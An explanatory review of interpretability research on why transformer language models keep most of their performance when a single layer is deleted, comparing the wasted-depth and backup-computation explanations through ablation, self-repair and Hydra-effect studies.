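# Why language models survive the loss of a layer: wasted depth or backup computation

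## Layer deletion and the competing explanations for its small effect

A large language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Almost all such models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers that share one architecture but have different learned weights. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use in experiments, has 12 layers, and Meta's LLaMA-2-7B has 32. Anyone with the weights can run the model with one layer skipped, and for most layers in the middle of the stack the predictions barely change. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found that models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their prediction accuracy after one layer was deleted or two adjacent layers were swapped. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) tested 31 of LLaMA-2-7B's layers and found that removing any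 one of 21 of them raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by less than 0.5.

The small effect of deleting a layer has two competing explanations. Under wasted depth, training leaves much of the layer stack idle or inefficiently used. Under backup computation, the layer does real work, and other parts of the network compensate when it is removed. Engineers who prune layers to make models smaller and faster would like to know whether those layers were useful. The question matters more to researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what each part of a network does, because one of their main methods is to delete a part and infer its job from what breaks. If other parts compensate, this method underestimates the importance of the parts that have backups. Researchers still commonly infer from a small drop in performance that a layer is redundant. *Post-LayerNorm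 Is Back* (2026), for instance, measures a layer's redundancy by how much perplexity rises when it is removed, with a smaller rise counting as more redundancy.

### The transformer as a running sum

Each token position carries a vector, the residual stream, which starts out as an encoding of the token itself. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(Norm(h(l)))

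Here h(l) is the residual stream on entry to layer l, Norm rescales it to a standard size, and f is the layer's own computation, which has two sublayers. The attention sublayer, a set of parallel units called heads, brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The MLP sublayer, a small feed-forward network, then processes each position separately. The equation simplifies this slightly, because the attention output is added to the stream before the MLP runs; *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) gives both steps. A design that normalises the input to each sublayer but not the stream itself is called pre-norm, and it is the usual choice.

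Write c(l) for what layer l adds, so that c(l) = h(l+1) − h(l). Over a stack of L layers the additions pile up:

h(L) = h(0) + c(0) + c(1) + … + c(L−1)

The model then normalises the final stream, h(L), one last time and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores, W · Norm(h(L)), are the logits, and a softmax function converts them to probabilities. Lowering one token's logit by 0.2 while the others stay fixed reduces that token's odds by about 18 per cent.

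Deleting layer l means setting h(l+1) equal to h(l), which removes the layer's contribution c(l) at every token position. The other layers keep their weights and the stream still runs from bottom to top, so deletion does not cut the network in half. But every later layer now computes from a stream that lacks c(l), so c(l+1), c(l+2) and the rest all change, and the final normalisation divides by a different number. Much of the dispute is about these changes.

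Deletion also measures only a layer's marginal contribution with the rest of the model in place, which is narrower than the word "redundant" suggests. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, distinguishes it from two related tests: copying one layer's weights into another's slot, which tests whether one layer can substitute for the other, and exchanging two layers, which tests whether their order matters. A layer can look dispensable on one of the three tests and essential on another. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) argues that redundancy depends on the combination of model, objective and dataset, so changing the objective or the dataset can change which layers look removable. A result cited by Csordás and colleagues gives this some support. Earlier researchers removed half of a model's layers with little loss on a multiple-choice knowledge test but could not do the same for mathematics.

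### Ablation, direct effect and total effect

Deletion belongs to a wider family of interventions known as ablations. The experimenter overwrites a component's output z with some other value and lets the rest of the model run. The component may be a layer, a sublayer, a single head or a single neuron. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, set out the usual choices, of which three matter here:

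- Zero ablation: z → 0.
- Mean ablation: z → the average of z over many prompts.
- Resample ablation: z → z(x′), the component's output on some other prompt x′.

Mean ablation inserts an average output once. Resample ablation inserts a real output from another prompt, repeats this for many prompts, and averages the effects. Deleting a layer amounts to zero-ablating both of its sublayers. Zero is the easiest value to insert, but it is often the most unusual one for the rest of the network, which has usually never run without a component's output. Part of a deletion's effect may therefore come from the unfamiliar input.

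The total effect of an ablation is the change in the answer's logit when all later components are free to respond:

total effect = logit(x, with z replaced) − logit(x)

The direct effect leaves those responses out. It is what the component's own output adds to the answer's logit with every other component held fixed:

direct effect = (w · z) / s

where w is the row of W for the answer token, with the fixed weights of the final normalisation folded in, and s is the size by which that normalisation divides the stream in the intact run. With s fixed, the logits are a plain sum over components, and a single intact run yields every direct effect at once. The measure has a blind spot. A component that only prepares material for later layers has a direct effect near zero, however much depends on it.

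A related tool, the logit lens, applies the output map to the residual stream at layer l, computing W · Norm(h(l)). This gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer.

If nothing later responds, removing a component should cost about as much as its direct effect. Often it costs less. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap:

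self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's own direct effect

For example, if an attention head has a direct effect of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The term refers to this difference, whatever its cause.

### What each explanation predicts

Wasted depth covers two claims that people often confuse. The first is that the layer does almost nothing, either because its addition c(l) is tiny next to the stream or because it lies in directions that no later component uses. Later components should then barely change when the layer is deleted, and holding them fixed should not affect how much the deletion hurts performance. Deleting the layer along with another should do little more damage than deleting the other layer alone.

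The other claim is that the layer does something useful that fewer layers could have done. Csordás and colleagues raise this possibility when they ask whether deeper models compute things that shallow ones cannot, or spread the same kind of computation over more steps. On this account c(l) is useful, but removing it does little damage because it is a small step. Removing many such steps should hurt performance considerably. The proper test is whether a shallower network, trained from the start, does as well. Deleting a layer from a trained network is at best an indirect test, because the network learned its weights with that layer in place.

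Backup computation predicts that a layer can contribute a lot in the intact model and still have a small total effect when removed. Removing the layer while holding later components at their intact values should therefore do more damage. Removing the layer and its backup together should do more damage than the two separate removals added together. Philosophers of causation call this pattern preemption, and *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) uses their standard example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. The bottle would have broken even without her throw, because Billy's rock would have hit it.

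The same paper finds the pattern in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the name of the person receiving something. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced head outputs with values from another prompt, the heads that normally supply the name had an effect of only 0.14, while the group of backup heads scored 0.74. One-at-a-time ablation would therefore rank the backups above the primary heads. The researchers then averaged over many runs that altered components in varying groups and held some of the later ones at their intact values. This reversed the order, with 1.16 for the primary heads and 0.60 for the backups.

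One form of compensation comes from a later component that is inactive in the intact model and switches on after the damage. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe the name-completion heads this way. Ablating the three primary heads changes the margin between the right name and the wrong one by only 0.28 logits out of 2.57, and they attribute this small change to eight backup heads. They also prove that the usual component-by-component measurements of the intact model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from a component that does nothing. This is a problem for the wasted-depth explanation, because a layer with a tiny output and a negligible effect when deleted may be idle, or it may be the backup for another layer that nobody has removed yet.

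Alternatively, the later component may be active all along, pushing against the earlier signal. Removing the signal then removes the opposition too, so the answer changes little even though the later component has taken over nothing. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, call such a component a counterweight and argue that counterweights explain self-repair in general. Their evidence, one true-or-false task in four models and seven heads from the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, is thin for a general claim. Their description of that circuit also conflicts with the one given by Gong and colleagues.

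Another possible explanation is ensemble averaging, in which many layers make similar corrections whose partly independent errors cancel when added together, so no single layer is essential. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* that most layers of current models work this way, which they describe as inefficient yet robust.

### What "deliberate" can mean

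The word "repair" suggests a purpose, but a trained network has no purposes in the everyday sense. Borrowing from how biologists discuss traits, we can call a response to damage deliberate if training selected it because it helps when a component fails, and a by-product if training selected something else and the offsetting response came along with it.

Training would favor backup components only if other components sometimes failed during it. Dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, causes such failures deliberately, so backups would be unsurprising in a model trained with it. But McGrath and colleagues observed the Hydra effect, in which one attention layer compensates for the loss of another, in a model trained without dropout. They suggest that gradient descent, the training procedure itself, may occasionally break a component, and that this natural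 form of dropout favors robustness. They call this a conjecture, and supporting it would require a record of such breakages during training.

At least one clear mechanism produces self-repair as a by-product rather than a backup. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was intentional, but then traced part of it to the final normalisation. Ablating a head tends to shrink the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. They estimate that this accounts for up to around 30 per cent of self-repair on average, and they leave open how much of the rest is also a side effect.

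A component can become active after a model is damaged even if training never selected it to do so. Rushing and Nanda sketch how this could happen. Suppose an early layer marks a task as needing to be done, several later heads can do it, and the first of them does it and clears the mark. If that head is ablated, the mark stays and the next capable head does the task. The second head looks just like a backup, but it is only following the same rule it follows in the intact model.

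### Three networks that lose 0.2 logits

The table shows how much layers A and B each add to the logit of the correct answer in three invented networks, where A comes before B. Everything else is held constant, including the final normalisation.

| Network | A, intact | B, intact | Sum, intact | B after deleting A | Sum after deleting A | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nothing responds | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
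| 2. B rises | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 3. B stops opposing | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |

Deleting A lowers the answer's logit by 0.2 in all three networks. That may be all that matters to someone pruning a network, at least until they delete a second layer. But A's role differs widely between the networks, and the total effect alone is not enough to distinguish them. In network 1, A makes a minor contribution. In network 2, A supplies all of the answer's support, and B replaces most of it when A is deleted. In network 3, A writes just as strongly as in network 2, but B cancels four-fifths of that before it reaches the output, and after the deletion neither layer contributes anything.

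Measuring A's direct effect as well distinguishes network 1 from the other two. Self-repair is 0 in network 1 and 0.8 in networks 2 and 3, which shows that something offset the loss in those two but not what it was. Holding B at its intact value doesn't separate networks 2 and 3 either, because deleting A then has an effect of 1.0 in both. Distinguishing them requires measuring B's contribution before the deletion, which is 0 in network 2 and −0.8 in network 3.

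Even that does not settle how B works in network 2. B might be a switch that stays off until A's signal falls below some level. Or it might start from a constant 0.8 and subtract an amount proportional to A's signal, which is 0.8 while A is intact. Both versions produce 0 before the deletion and 0.8 after it. Ahmad and colleagues point out that ablation in general samples only one point on a curve, which is not enough to determine the curve's shape. Their remedy is to vary the strength of the signal. With A at half strength, the proportional version of B adds 0.4, while a switch with a threshold below half strength still adds nothing.

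## Experiments that delete or reorder single layers

### From image networks to language models

Researchers deleted layers from image classifiers before they tried it on language models. A residual network, or ResNet, is an image classifier whose blocks add their outputs to a running sum, much as transformer layers do. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, trained a ResNet with 54 blocks to sort small photographs into ten classes, then deleted one block at a time without retraining. Most deletions made no noticeable difference, although the researchers had expected networks to break because a deletion changes the input to every later block. Deleting one of the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution had a modest effect. In a 15-layer VGG network, an older design with no running sum, deleting any layer reduced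 accuracy to chance.

Veit and colleagues also swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks in the ResNet. The error rose smoothly as the order became more scrambled. They had not used stochastic depth, a training method that skips random layers, so the network had not been trained to run with blocks missing.

Their explanation starts by writing out the running sum in full. With two blocks, f1 and f2, and an input y0, the output is

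y2 = y0 + f1(y0) + f2(y0 + f1(y0))

A signal can pass through each block or around it, so two blocks give four paths from input to output, and n blocks give 2^n. Deleting a block removes half of the paths, whereas deleting a layer from VGG removes its only path. Veit and colleagues concluded that the paths do not depend strongly on each other and behave like an ensemble, a group of models that vote on the answer. The path count alone does not establish this, because losing half the paths does little harm only if the other half carry much the same information. Deleting a block measures the harm but does not show what the paths carry. The paths also overlap. Because f2 is a nonlinear function of y0 + f1(y0), its output does not split cleanly into a part that came through f1 and a part that went around it.

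In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) repeated the deletion test on Pythia 6.9B, a 32-layer language model from the research group EleutherAI. Only the first layer was crucial; deleting any one of the other 31 barely raised perplexity. They knew of no earlier replication in transformers, although Lad and colleagues cite similar 2021 work on image transformers.

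Belrose and colleagues also checked whether each layer's addition to the residual stream points in a direction that lowers the loss, the quantity that training minimises. At every layer, it did at least 95 per cent of the time. The alignment was weak, with a cosine similarity that never exceeded 0.05 in absolute value (perfect alignment would be 1), but it was far stronger than chance would produce in so many dimensions. This is evidence that even the deletable layers contribute to the prediction. It is consistent with a model that reaches its prediction through many small steps and can usually do without any one of them.

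### Deletions and swaps in GPT-2 and Pythia

Lad and colleagues tested four GPT-2 models, with 12 to 48 layers, and four Pythia models, with 24 or 32, on one million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They either deleted a layer or swapped two adjacent layers, then measured how often the altered and intact models ranked the same token first, how much their probability distributions differed, and how uncertain the altered model had become. They measured the difference between distributions with the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart.

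The figure of 72 to 95 per cent is for the first measure, agreement with the intact model's top choice. At the lower end, the altered model makes a different top choice at more than one position in four. Even at 95 per cent agreement, the remaining differences can matter in a long text. If they were independent, the altered model would have a 0.6 per cent chance of choosing the same 100 tokens in a row as the intact one. Many of the differences would be harmless, such as swapping one synonym for another, but a wrong digit would spoil a calculation.

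Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic and made the models' predictions highly uncertain. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the embedding, the step that turns each token into a vector, so deleting it gives the rest of the network input unlike anything it received in training. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia, but GPT-2's predictions stayed largely the same.

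Between these extremes, swapping two adjacent layers did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that some of the layers' operations commute, meaning they give the same result in either order. A swap also keeps both layers in the network, so the comparison suggests that the deleted layer was contributing something.

From these results and several other measurements, they propose that language models process text in four stages:

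- Detokenization: early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
- Feature engineering: the next layers build up information about meaning and context, while the logit lens registers little progress towards the next token.
- Prediction ensembling: from about halfway up, many neurons that each promote certain tokens jointly turn this information into a prediction.
- Residual sharpening: in the final layers, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them, and clear away features and candidates that would add noise.

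Deletion supplies only part of the evidence for this scheme. It distinguishes the ends of the network from the middle, but the model can lose any single middle layer without much harm, so deletion can't locate the boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling. Lad and colleagues locate it with the logit lens and with counts of token-promoting neurons, which appear around the midpoint and peak about 85 per cent of the way through the network. To test for ensembling, they trained simple classifiers to predict from neuron activity whether the next token would end in "-ing". Classifiers that read a group of neurons did better than any that read a single neuron. This shows that the information is spread across neurons, but not that the model could lose some of them without harm. The evidence for residual sharpening is also inconsistent, since reordering the final layers broke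 Pythia but not GPT-2.

Lad and colleagues explain this robustness the way Veit and colleagues explained it in ResNets. They suspect that residual connections let training form an ensemble of many shallow sub-networks, so that the model depends little on any one path, and they cite self-repair as support. But in self-repair, later components change what they do when an earlier one is removed, whereas the remaining members of an ensemble can work exactly as before.

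Lad and colleagues also suspect that GPT-2 is more robust than Pythia because OpenAI trained it with dropout. But GPT-2 models also have fewer parameters per layer. Dividing total parameters by layers gives about 31 million for GPT-2 XL and 58 million for the similarly sized Pythia 1.4B, so deleting a layer removes almost twice as much of the Pythia model. The families also arrange the attention and MLP sublayers differently. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes. Doing so would require training matched models with and without dropout.

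### Four tests of redundancy

The swap results leave open what it means for two layers to be similar. Garcia compared deletion with replacement (copying one layer over another), interchange (exchanging two layers) and weight averaging (merging two layers into one). For replacement and interchange, Garcia measured the KL divergence between the intact and altered models' predictions. Replacement can go in either direction, so Garcia used the larger of the two divergences.

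In GPT-2-Medium, which has 24 layers, replacement and interchange give similar distances. The replacement distance is 2.60 for the first pair of adjacent layers but below 0.1 for the other 22 pairs, including 0.036 for layers 4 and 5. Deleting layer 5 raises perplexity on Wikipedia text from 19.19 to 20.17, or 5.1 per cent. Deleting layer 13 raises it by 6.5 per cent, and deleting layer 15 by 5.4 per cent. Yet averaging the weights of layers 4 and 5 raises perplexity by 677 per cent. Two layers can compute nearly the same function with very different weights, for instance if they have similar neurons in a different order, and the averaged weights may then compute neither function.

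The tests' results differ more in newer models. The table compares Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The last two rows show how much perplexity rises after deleting the single layer that each test ranks safest to remove.

| Garcia's measurements | Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest replacement distance | 0.171 (layers 15 and 17) | 0.005 (layers 11 and 12) |
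| Smallest interchange distance | 0.056 (layers 25 and 26) | 0.001 (layers 25 and 26) |
| Cost of deleting replacement's choice | 11.2% (layer 32) | 9.2% (layer 11) |
| Cost of deleting interchange's choice | 2.5% (layer 17) | 9.2% (layer 25) |

The choice of test matters a great deal for Qwen3-8B, and still does when three layers are removed (48.1 versus 10.2 per cent), but it makes almost no difference for Llama-3.1-8B.

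The table also shows that similar layers are not necessarily dispensable. Llama's layers 11 and 12 are so alike that either can replace the other with almost no change in the predictions, yet deleting layer 11 raises perplexity by 9.2 per cent. The predictions seem to depend on a step of that kind, but not on that particular layer. In Qwen3-8B, none of the tested layers can replace a neighbour well, but deleting layer 17 raises perplexity only slightly. One reason may be that replacing a layer means running another one twice, which can itself do harm. The comparison is rough, because Garcia measured the distances on short prompts and the perplexity on Wikipedia text, and used more and longer prompts for Qwen than for Llama. Still, a layer can evidently be deleted with little harm even when no neighbour does the same job.

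Swap distances are only moderately good predictors of how much deleting layers harms a model. For replacement, the rank correlation between swap distance and harm from deletion is 0.78 in Qwen3-8B and 0.64 in Pythia 1.4B. In GPT-2-Medium it is −0.23, which Garcia interprets as weak confirmation, although a negative correlation would ordinarily mean that removing the more similar pairs harms the model more.

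The gap between replacement and interchange grows during training. Garcia tracked it for adjacent layers in two 24-layer Pythia models, using checkpoints that EleutherAI published from many points in training. Before training, the replacement distance exceeded the interchange distance by about 0.035 on average in both models. By the end, the average difference was 0.263 in the 410-million-parameter model and 0.403 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, though it did not rise steadily. This suggests that layers specialise during training in ways that make duplicating them more disruptive than reordering them. A minority of pairs accounts for much of the effect, since the median difference in the larger model is only 0.067.

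### How the cost depends on the task

Perplexity on ordinary text is only one way to measure the damage from deleting a layer. When Garcia deleted the layer of Qwen3-8B ranked safest to remove by interchange, the model kept about 96 per cent of its accuracy on two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy. It kept only 75 per cent on LAMBADA, where it must produce the exact last word of a passage. Such percentages overstate how much ability survives on multiple-choice tests, because guessing among four options already scores 25 per cent. Even without its first layer, GPT-2-Medium kept 62.5 per cent of its average accuracy on six benchmarks.

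In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) deleted single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored both models in two ways on the same questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. When they scored the models by the likelihood of each answer option, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the models had to generate an answer, deleting middle and deeper layers also lowered scores substantially.

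Under likelihood scoring, the right option only has to be more likely than a few others, so a deletion can change the model's predictions considerably without changing its score. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to multi-step reasoning and long-range coherence. A more mundane possibility is that the altered model still favours the right option but fails to state it in a form the scoring program recognises.

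Their mathematics results show a similar contrast. On MathQA, a multiple-choice test, no deletion lowered Llama-3.1-8B's standard accuracy by more than about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems for which the model writes out its working, the worst deletions lowered accuracy by about 0.6.

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, found that layer 23 in Qwen-2.5-7B and layers 15 and 18 in Llama-3.1-8B were critical for mathematics. Deleting them reduced accuracy on GSM8K and on a harder mathematics test by 60 to 80 per cent, whereas the largest drops on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, were 10 to 30 per cent. Qwen still wrote fluently without layer 23. The same layers remained critical after further training to follow instructions, to imitate a stronger model, or to solve problems by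 reinforcement learning.

The need to generate text does not explain this fragility. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, an overlapping team, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), deleted single layers from instruction-tuned Qwen, Llama and Mistral models and tested them on GSM8K problems, coding and news summarisation. Deleting certain layers sharply reduced performance on mathematics and code, while summarisation stayed mostly stable.

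Repetitive loops, a common failure in models with missing layers, do not explain all of the drop in scores either. The text remained largely coherent near the sharpest drops in Qwen and Llama. In Mistral, deleting layer 24 made the model ramble after a valid answer but did not lower its score.

The remaining possibility is that small errors accumulate over a long solution. To test this, Shrestha and colleagues used 200 short arithmetic problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and looked only at the first token of the answer. Deleting layers near the middle of Llama substantially reduced both the probability of the right digit and how often the model ranked it first, so these deletions damage arithmetic itself. In one word problem, a model with missing layers correctly worked out that it had to multiply 32 by 6 but gave the result as 364.

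Deleting layer 23 of Qwen also sharply increased the number of unmatched parentheses in code. Nepal and colleagues had identified this layer as critical for mathematical reasoning, but the effect on parentheses suggests that it does something more general, or several different things.

Average perplexity can easily hide losses like these. If one token in a thousand depends on arithmetic, and a deletion makes the right digit 20 times less likely, the loss on that token rises by about 3, but the average loss rises by only 0.003 and perplexity by 0.3 per cent. Lad and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their study, which averages over a million tokens and may hide effects on particular kinds of token.

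### What a tolerated deletion leaves open

A small drop in performance after deleting a layer shows only that the network can work without it on the inputs tested. A large drop is stronger evidence that the layer matters, but it does not prove that the layer was processing information about the input. Belrose and colleagues point out that later components may rely on a roughly constant value from an earlier one, so setting that value to zero can hurt performance even if it never varied with the input. Comparing deletion with mean ablation, which leaves the constant in place, would help to separate these cases.

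When deleting a layer does little damage, the cause remains unknown, as it did for the three invented networks. The contrast between tasks does not identify the cause either. Without layer 23, Qwen may lose arithmetic but still write fluently because it has backups for writing and none for arithmetic, or because arithmetic uses the layer more. These experiments compared only final outputs and did not measure how later layers responded.

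## Experiments that read later layers after one layer is ablated

Distinguishing an idle layer from one whose loss later layers make up for requires measurements inside the network. The experimenter runs the intact model on a prompt and records each sublayer's direct effect on the answer's logit, then ablates one sublayer and repeats the measurements on the same prompt. The ablation can't affect earlier sublayers, so any difference is either the missing contribution itself or a response to its absence.

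McGrath and colleagues add up the responses in a single number, the compensatory effect. When the attention sublayer of layer k is ablated, it is

CE(k) = Σ(l > k) ΔDE(attention l) + Σ(l ≥ k) ΔDE(MLP l)

where ΔDE is a sublayer's direct effect after the ablation minus its direct effect in the intact model. The second sum starts at layer k because the MLP there runs after the attention. If the replacement output adds nothing to the answer and the final normalisation keeps its intact scale, then

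total effect = −DE(k) + CE(k)

An idle layer's direct and compensatory effects are both near zero, while a compensated layer's are both large but nearly cancel. The sum of the two effects can't distinguish a backup from a counterweight, and neither can the self-repair figure for the three invented networks. Telling them apart takes the individual readings, which include what each later sublayer was doing before the ablation.

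### The Hydra effect in Chinchilla 7B

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this design to a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from the company's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout or stochastic depth. They took 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. Each prompt gives a subject and a relation for the model to complete, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. At the last position of each prompt, they tracked the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first, relative to the average logit over the vocabulary.

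The experiments resample-ablated each attention and MLP sublayer in turn, replacing its output using activations from each of 15 other prompts. Single replacements gave noisy results, but on average they brought the ablated sublayer's own direct effect close to zero, as an ablation should.

For most prompts and layers, total effects were smaller than direct effects. The researchers had expected them to be at least as large, because ablating a layer removes its contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it. The two measures also correlated poorly except in the late layers.

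In one example, ablating the attention sublayer of layer 18 made the attention sublayer of layer 20 contribute much more to the answer than it had in the intact model. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. The other attention sublayers hardly changed. Many later MLPs, which had been lowering the answer's logit, lowered it less, which the researchers call a reduction in erasure.

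The rise in layer 20 resembles network 2, and the reduced erasure resembles network 3. Ensemble averaging alone does not easily explain such a sharp rise in one later sublayer. But McGrath and colleagues described these first examples as largely anecdotal, so they then measured the compensatory effect of every ablation on every prompt.

At each layer, they fitted a line relating the compensatory effect to the direct effect across prompts. The fit was closest for attention at layer 23, where it explained 92 per cent of the variance, so the response there was predictable but not necessarily complete. Completeness depends on the slope, which was below one at every layer past layer 13. When a middle layer was ablated, later layers together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Ablating an attention sublayer that adds 1.0 to the answer's logit would then lower that logit by about 0.3.

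### Which response dominates at which depth

The 70 per cent comes partly from later attention contributing more and partly from later MLPs erasing less. Changes in attention play the larger part after ablations in early layers. By layer 22 the MLP response is the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost all of the response comes from MLPs erasing less.

The most predictable compensation in the study therefore seems to come from counterweights and is hardly backup. Cases like layers 18 and 20, where a later attention sublayer gains influence, are better evidence for backup computation.

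Even there, it is unclear whether the later sublayer switches on after the ablation or follows the same rule as before. McGrath and colleagues found approximately linear responses, which seems to favour a proportional rule, but they fitted their lines across prompts, and for each prompt they compared only an intact sublayer with an ablated one. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the signal within each prompt.

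### What the Chinchilla readings miss

The study tests only factual recall in one model, at the last position of short prompts, and it ablates sublayers, not whole layers. After an attention ablation, the MLP in the same layer can respond, and the formula counts that response as compensation. Deleting the whole layer would also remove this MLP, so the 70 per cent figure does not carry over directly to layer deletion.

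Tracking only the top-ranked token leaves the purpose of the erasure uncertain, because the late MLPs may be suppressing that token in particular or recalibrating the scores of many tokens. McGrath and colleagues leave this question open.

They also measured only effects on logits, so their results do not show whether the sublayer that compensates in the logits also replaces information that later layers would have read.

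That gap is widest in the early layers, which had large total effects but almost no direct effect. By the equation above, nearly all of the damage comes from later sublayers contributing less, so the "compensatory" effect is mostly negative and measures damage spreading through the network. If an early layer did have a perfect backup that restored the missing information before any later sublayer used it, its direct and compensatory effects would both be near zero, and the layer would look idle. Ahmad and colleagues make the related criticism that direct effects become less reliable further from the output, which they say is why researchers using them have found compensating components only in late layers.

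### Preventing the response

A complementary test is to hold later components at their intact values, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues did in GPT-2 small. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, combined this test with before-and-after readings in open models. They ablated groups of attention heads, not whole layers, on the name-completion task, and measured the margin between the logits of the right name and the wrong one. Their accounting is

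loss of margin = direct effect removed − reduced opposition − net change elsewhere − change from normalisation

Reduced opposition comes from a few heads that lower the logit of a name the model is about to predict. In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten of the heads that supply the name triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Reduced opposition accounted for 0.32 of this, and the net change elsewhere for 0.51. Gupta and colleagues call this net change the backup response, but it covers every other head and MLP, so a late MLP that erased less would count towards it.

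Repair depended heavily on model size. In six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the researchers compared ablations that removed 0.5 logits of direct effect. The smallest model recovered the whole loss and ended with a slightly larger margin than before the ablation, while the largest lost 0.38 logits. Reduced opposition offset about 73 per cent of the removed effect in the smallest model but only a little over 10 per cent in the largest, which had much less opposition to reduce. A compensation figure from one 7-billion-parameter model is therefore a poor guide to compensation in models of other sizes.

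For the prevention test, the researchers removed roughly 0.8 logits and held selected heads at their intact outputs while the rest of the model ran normally. The table gives the loss of margin in three of the six models.

| Pythia model | Direct effect removed | Loss, all free to respond | Loss, backup heads held | Loss, backup and opposing heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
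| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

Holding the backup heads fixed made the loss worse in all six models, so their responses protected the answer. In the 12-billion-parameter model, doing so added about 0.30 logits to the loss, although the net response of all the heads outside the ablated and opposing groups was only 0.07. The gap may arise partly because some heads rise while others fall, and partly because the responding heads influence later components. The compensatory effect in Chinchilla is also a net sum, so a small value does not show that later layers failed to protect the answer.

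### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

While the late MLPs in Chinchilla oppose a particular token, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a more general opposition between neighbouring layers in intact models. For every pair of layers, they computed the cosine similarity between the vectors that the two layers add to the residual stream, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven open model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer's vector tended to point partly against the previous layer's. The similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2 and fell as low as −0.4, and the opposition was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. Layers further apart added vectors in unrelated or mildly similar directions.

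This is far from chance, since the cosine similarity of two random vectors in Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096-dimensional stream has a standard deviation of only about 0.016. The pattern develops during training. In the published checkpoints of OLMo 7B, it was absent 5 per cent of the way through pretraining, had appeared in the middle of the network by 21 per cent, and then strengthened and spread. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lack it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this may be because both designs include dropout.

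Attention sublayers in different layers tend to write in similar directions, while MLPs write in directions opposed to the outputs of the previous MLP and the attention sublayer just before them. The MLPs therefore seem to do most of the correction, as they do most of the erasure in Chinchilla.

If two neighbouring layers write vectors of equal length, a cosine similarity of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of what the first wrote. Most of the first layer's output survives, so the average opposition is too weak to explain by itself why deleting a layer does so little damage. However, Patrawala and colleagues used a linear approximation of the second layer and found that this layer completely reverses additions in some directions and reinforces them in others.

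They propose that one layer writes several candidate interpretations and the next layer, which has gathered more context, rejects the wrong ones. For example, at the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, but only the millions feature fits the whole number. They did not test this hypothesis directly.

They tested whether the second layer responds to the first by scaling the first layer's contribution to the second layer's input from zero to twice its normal size. The second layer's opposition to the first layer's output grew almost linearly with that contribution. At zero, which approximates deleting the first layer, the cosine similarity between the two outputs became positive, so the second layer wrote partly in the direction of the missing output. This was strongest in early layers, where direct effects on the logits reveal little.

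This is closer to the proportional version of layer B than to a switch. The experiment does not measure how much of the missing output returns, because cosine similarity measures direction, not size. Patrawala and colleagues also caution that such extreme scaling puts the model in states that never occur in normal use, and that the positive response may come from a separate self-repair mechanism.

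### Whole-layer tests in OLMo and in models for tables

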